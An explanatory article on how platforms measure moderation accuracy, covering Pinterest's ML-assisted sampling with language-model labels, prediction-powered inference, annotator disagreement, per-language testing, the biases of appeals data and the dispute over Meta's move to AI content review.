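Pinterest has largely replaced human labels with labels from a language model for this kind of measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that violate each policy.

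In its simplest form, the system makes a post's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score from an existing classifier. A small constant keeps posts with very low scores in the running. Posts without a score get a typical one, so the system doesn't overlook new posts. The estimate then divides by each post's chance of selection. Since the views cancel out, each sampled post counts for roughly 1 ÷ score. Here is a tiny invented sample:

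| Risk score | Label | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Violation | 1.25 |
| 0.80 | Violation | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | Acceptable | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | Acceptable | 100 |

Two of the four sampled posts are violations, but the estimated prevalence is only 2.5 ÷ 105, or 2.4%. If the last post were also a violation, the estimate would be 98%. If it were the only violation, the estimate would be 95%. Because the weights are so uneven, the four posts provide about as much information as 1.1 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula. Pinterest tracks this effective sample size and can make the weights less extreme.

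Across three policy areas, using the risk scores made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each of these policies, which lets it detect weekly changes in prevalence of about 5–6.5%. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review alone.

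Before Pinterest uses the language model for a policy, the model must do well enough on a gold set labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people recheck a random part of each day's sample, and the company periodically tests the model on new gold sets. In internal tests, the model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of human reviewers' and its accuracy within about 3.2%.

A good F1 on a gold set is not enough to show that a prevalence estimate is right. Suppose a language model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable posts. On the invented platform, it would flag about 1,900 posts in a million, and prevalence would appear to be 0.19% instead of 0.1%. A standard correction removes the expected errors:

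true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f),

where r is the share of violations that the model catches and f is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags. With the right values, this gives 0.1%. But if a small validation set suggested that f was 0.15%, the corrected prevalence would be only about 0.04%. Measuring f to within a tenth of its value would take nearly 100,000 judgements of acceptable posts, about as many as the random sample that the platform couldn't afford.

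Pinterest generally leaves out this correction and monitors the model's error rates instead. That seems reasonable for detecting changes, provided the error rates stay stable, but it makes the absolute level less trustworthy. The company keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Dobi and colleagues also find that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. Extra labels from the same model wouldn't reduce the variation from those two sources.

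### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of model labels with a small random sample that people have also judged. The model's labels provide a first estimate, and the human sample shows how far off it is:

estimate = (share of all posts the model flags) + (average of human label − model label in the sample),

where a violation counts as 1 and an acceptable post as 0.

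Suppose the language model from the last example labels a month of posts and flags 0.19% of them. People judge 10,000 random posts without seeing its labels. They find that the model flagged ten acceptable posts and missed one violation. The average correction is (1 − 10) ÷ 10,000, or −0.09 percentage points, which lowers the estimated share of violating posts to 0.1%. The model's mistakes don't bias the corrected estimate, even if nobody knew about them beforehand.

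Prediction-powered inference saves more human work when the model's labels differ less often from the human labels. In a forum where 30% of comments break the rules, estimating that share with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 2,100 human judgements. If the model is wrong about 10% of comments, with equally many errors in each direction, the method needs about 1,000.

On the invented platform, this basic version of the method would save no human judgements. The model mislabels about 0.11% of posts, slightly more than the share that are violations, so measuring the correction would take about 110,000 judgements, compared with 99,900 without the model. More refined versions give the model's labels less weight. With the best weight, slightly under one half, about 57,000 judgements would be enough, but that is still more than 11 times the platform's budget. If the model wrongly flagged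 only 0.01% of acceptable posts, even the basic version would need only about 20,000. When violations are rare, a model's labels can replace most of the human ones only if the model wrongly flags a very small share of acceptable posts.

The method also gives wrong answers if the human sample isn't representative. If reviewers judge only reported posts, the sample won't show the model's errors on other posts. A sample from last month can miss errors on this month's slang, and a sample that the model trained on will make it look too accurate. The platform can still favour some posts, such as those on which its classifier and the language model disagree, if it records each post's chance of being selected and reweights the results. If people and the model make the same mistake, such as treating every quoted slur as an attack, the method doesn't correct it.

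### Whose labels count as correct

All of these methods measure how closely a model matches a set of labels, so someone has to decide whose labels to use. If three of five users want a joke removed, a classifier that removes it scores 100% against the majority label and 60% against the five individual labels.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to test classifiers against individuals without treating careless answers as real opinions. They estimated how consistently each person labels and used this to separate the person's stable opinion from noise, which Stanford HAI describes as ambivalence, inconsistency and misunderstanding. They then compared each of the classifier's predictions with the stable opinion of everyone who had labelled the item.

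A toxic comment classifier scored 0.95 when tested against the majority label for each comment, but the same classifier scored 0.73 when tested against individual people's judgements. The score, ROC AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The higher score showed that the classifier could predict the majority's view, but the majority label hid the many people who disagreed.

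Some of the remaining error is unavoidable for any classifier that gives everyone the same answer. In the data for the jury model, two reviewers of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time, so even choosing the best single verdict for each comment would contradict at least 23% of individual ratings. The deconvolution tries to remove the part of that 23% that is noise, but more training can't remove the rest.

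A model that predicts each person's answer separately can do better. *Venire* (2024), which presents a tool that decides which cases a panel of moderators should review, tested such a model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. The model's ROC AUC was 0.92 for the majority's verdict and 0.88 for individual ratings, a much smaller gap. Its accuracy was 86% and 82%, but labelling every comment acceptable would have been right for about 79% of majority verdicts and 71% of individual ratings.

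Whether 0.95 or 0.73 is the better description depends on what the classifier is for. If the invented platform has a written rule against insults, the right standard is the judgement of the people responsible for the rule. A user who prefers a different rule hasn't found an error in the classifier. If the platform says its filter reflects what users want, it should report the individual score as well, because the majority score leaves out everyone who was outvoted.

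### Testing languages and groups separately

An overall score can also hide a group of posts on which the classifier fails, such as posts about the religions missing from Silcock and Löwe's seed set. Suppose 3% of the platform's violations are in one small language. If the classifier catches 82% of the other violations but only 20% of these, its overall recall is still 80%.

The cheaper sampling design makes this failure harder to see, because most of the missed violations have low scores and reviewers see very few low-scoring posts. In the month-long sample of 28,200 posts, reviewers would expect to find about three violations in the small language, compared with about 11 if the classifier worked equally well there.

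Pinterest uses one daily sample to estimate prevalence separately by country, part of the service and age of post, and collects more labels when it needs finer detail. The invented platform could instead rank posts only against others in the same language. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 10 points, it needs roughly 60 known violations in each language, all found independently of the classifier.

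Wrongful removals are easier to check. Judging 100 removed posts in each of 20 languages would take about 17 hours and measure each language's precision to within about 6 points, if precision is around 90%. About one of the 20 results would fall outside its 95% range by chance, so the platform should collect a second sample before concluding that the classifier fails in a language. Reviewers must know the language well enough to recognize slang and irony. If a language model provides the labels, it also needs to be checked against a separate gold set for each language, since it may have the same weakness as the classifier.

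Platforms often don't know whether an author belongs to a particular religion or minority, but they can group posts by subject. They can also take 50 insults, change only the group each one targets, and see whether the verdict changes. This test finds inconsistencies with little effort, although it doesn't show how often real users encounter them.

### What appeals leave out

Appeals look like a free supply of test labels, because users point out mistakes and reviewers check them. But nobody appeals on behalf of a violation that stayed up, so appeals contain no direct information about recall. They are also an unreliable guide to wrongful removals. Suppose two groups of users each have 500 posts removed:

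| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful removals | 50 | 100 |
| Share of these that users appeal | 40% | 5% |
| Successful appeals | 20 | 5 |

The classifier makes twice as many mistakes about group B as about group A, but the appeals suggest that it makes four times as many about group A. Members of group B may appeal less often because they don't understand the notice, doubt that anyone will listen, or post again instead. Changing the appeal form could also double the number of successful appeals without any change in the classifier.

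Whether an appeal succeeds also depends on who decides it. If the same model removes a post and then rejects the appeal, its mistake never enters the records. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) says that users who wrongly lose their Facebook or Instagram accounts can often appeal only to more AI, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts. Both could be accurate if many cases never reach that final stage, but then the number of overturned bans would be a poor measure of how many were wrongful.

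Appeals can still reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. The platform needs its random checks of removed posts, which also cover users who never appealed, to find out how common an error is. User reports have a similar limitation for missed violations. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence on Pinterest correlated only weakly with the reports that reviewers confirmed.

### Meta's move to automated review

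Meta's rapid move to AI review shows how hard it is to judge a moderation system from the outside. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta planned to rely less on outside contractors and keep people for the most difficult and consequential decisions.

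The change seemed to be happening faster by June. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI tools already handled 50% of review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by year's end. The title overstates this evidence, because the percentages measure tasks, not staff. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the figure of more than 90% also applied only to specific content formats.

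On November 25, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who called the results a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get such mistakes fixed. Meta rejected the criticism and told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

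Both accounts could be true. Suppose 80% of decisions are in languages where the AI makes 30% fewer mistakes than people, and 20% are in languages where it makes 55% more. Overall, it would make 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people, or 13% fewer, but staff who work on the second group of languages would still see a sharp decline. Meta's systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. But the 98% figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

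The number of mistakes can also rise while the rate falls. If an AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, the total rises by 74%. Meta's *False Positive Volume* page says that its wrongful actions increase with enforcement even when precision is stable. A quarterly average can hide a temporary failure. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief part of the fourth quarter of 2025.

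Neither side's evidence is strong. The employees have inside knowledge of the system, but, as with appeals, they mostly see cases that go wrong badly enough to reach them. Some may also object to the job cuts. Meta has far more data, but it also has an interest in defending a change it has already made. It says it compares AI decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but the statement Harrison Dupré quotes doesn't include the sample size, results by language, or an explanation of what counted as a mistake.

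Meta's regular reports don't settle the dispute either. The precision figures for the first half of 2026 are global averages from before the Guardian's report. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. This is evidence of real improvement, but Meta said in March that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If the new method labels fewer borderline posts as violations, it could account for part of the decline, just as changes in reviewer training earlier raised the figure for Instagram.

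Better evidence would come from a random sample of posts with known selection probabilities, including posts that Meta left up. The AI system and reviewers following the old process would each judge the same posts. Independent experts who speak the language of each post would then decide which verdicts were right, without knowing whether they came from the AI system or a reviewer. Meta would publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and policy, along with the uncertainty and the total number of decisions. It would also label one sample of views with both the old and new methods to separate real changes from changes in measurement.

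Meta has the capacity to run such a test. If people are wrong about 10% of the sampled decisions and the AI about 8.7%, each would have to judge about 7,900 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and probably fewer if they judged the same items. Testing twenty languages would take at most about 158,000 items for each side, whereas Meta's reviewers handled more than 2 million a day in 2021. To test the employees' complaint about corrections, Meta could take a random sample of wrongful removals and publish how many it reversed, how long that took, and whether a person was involved.
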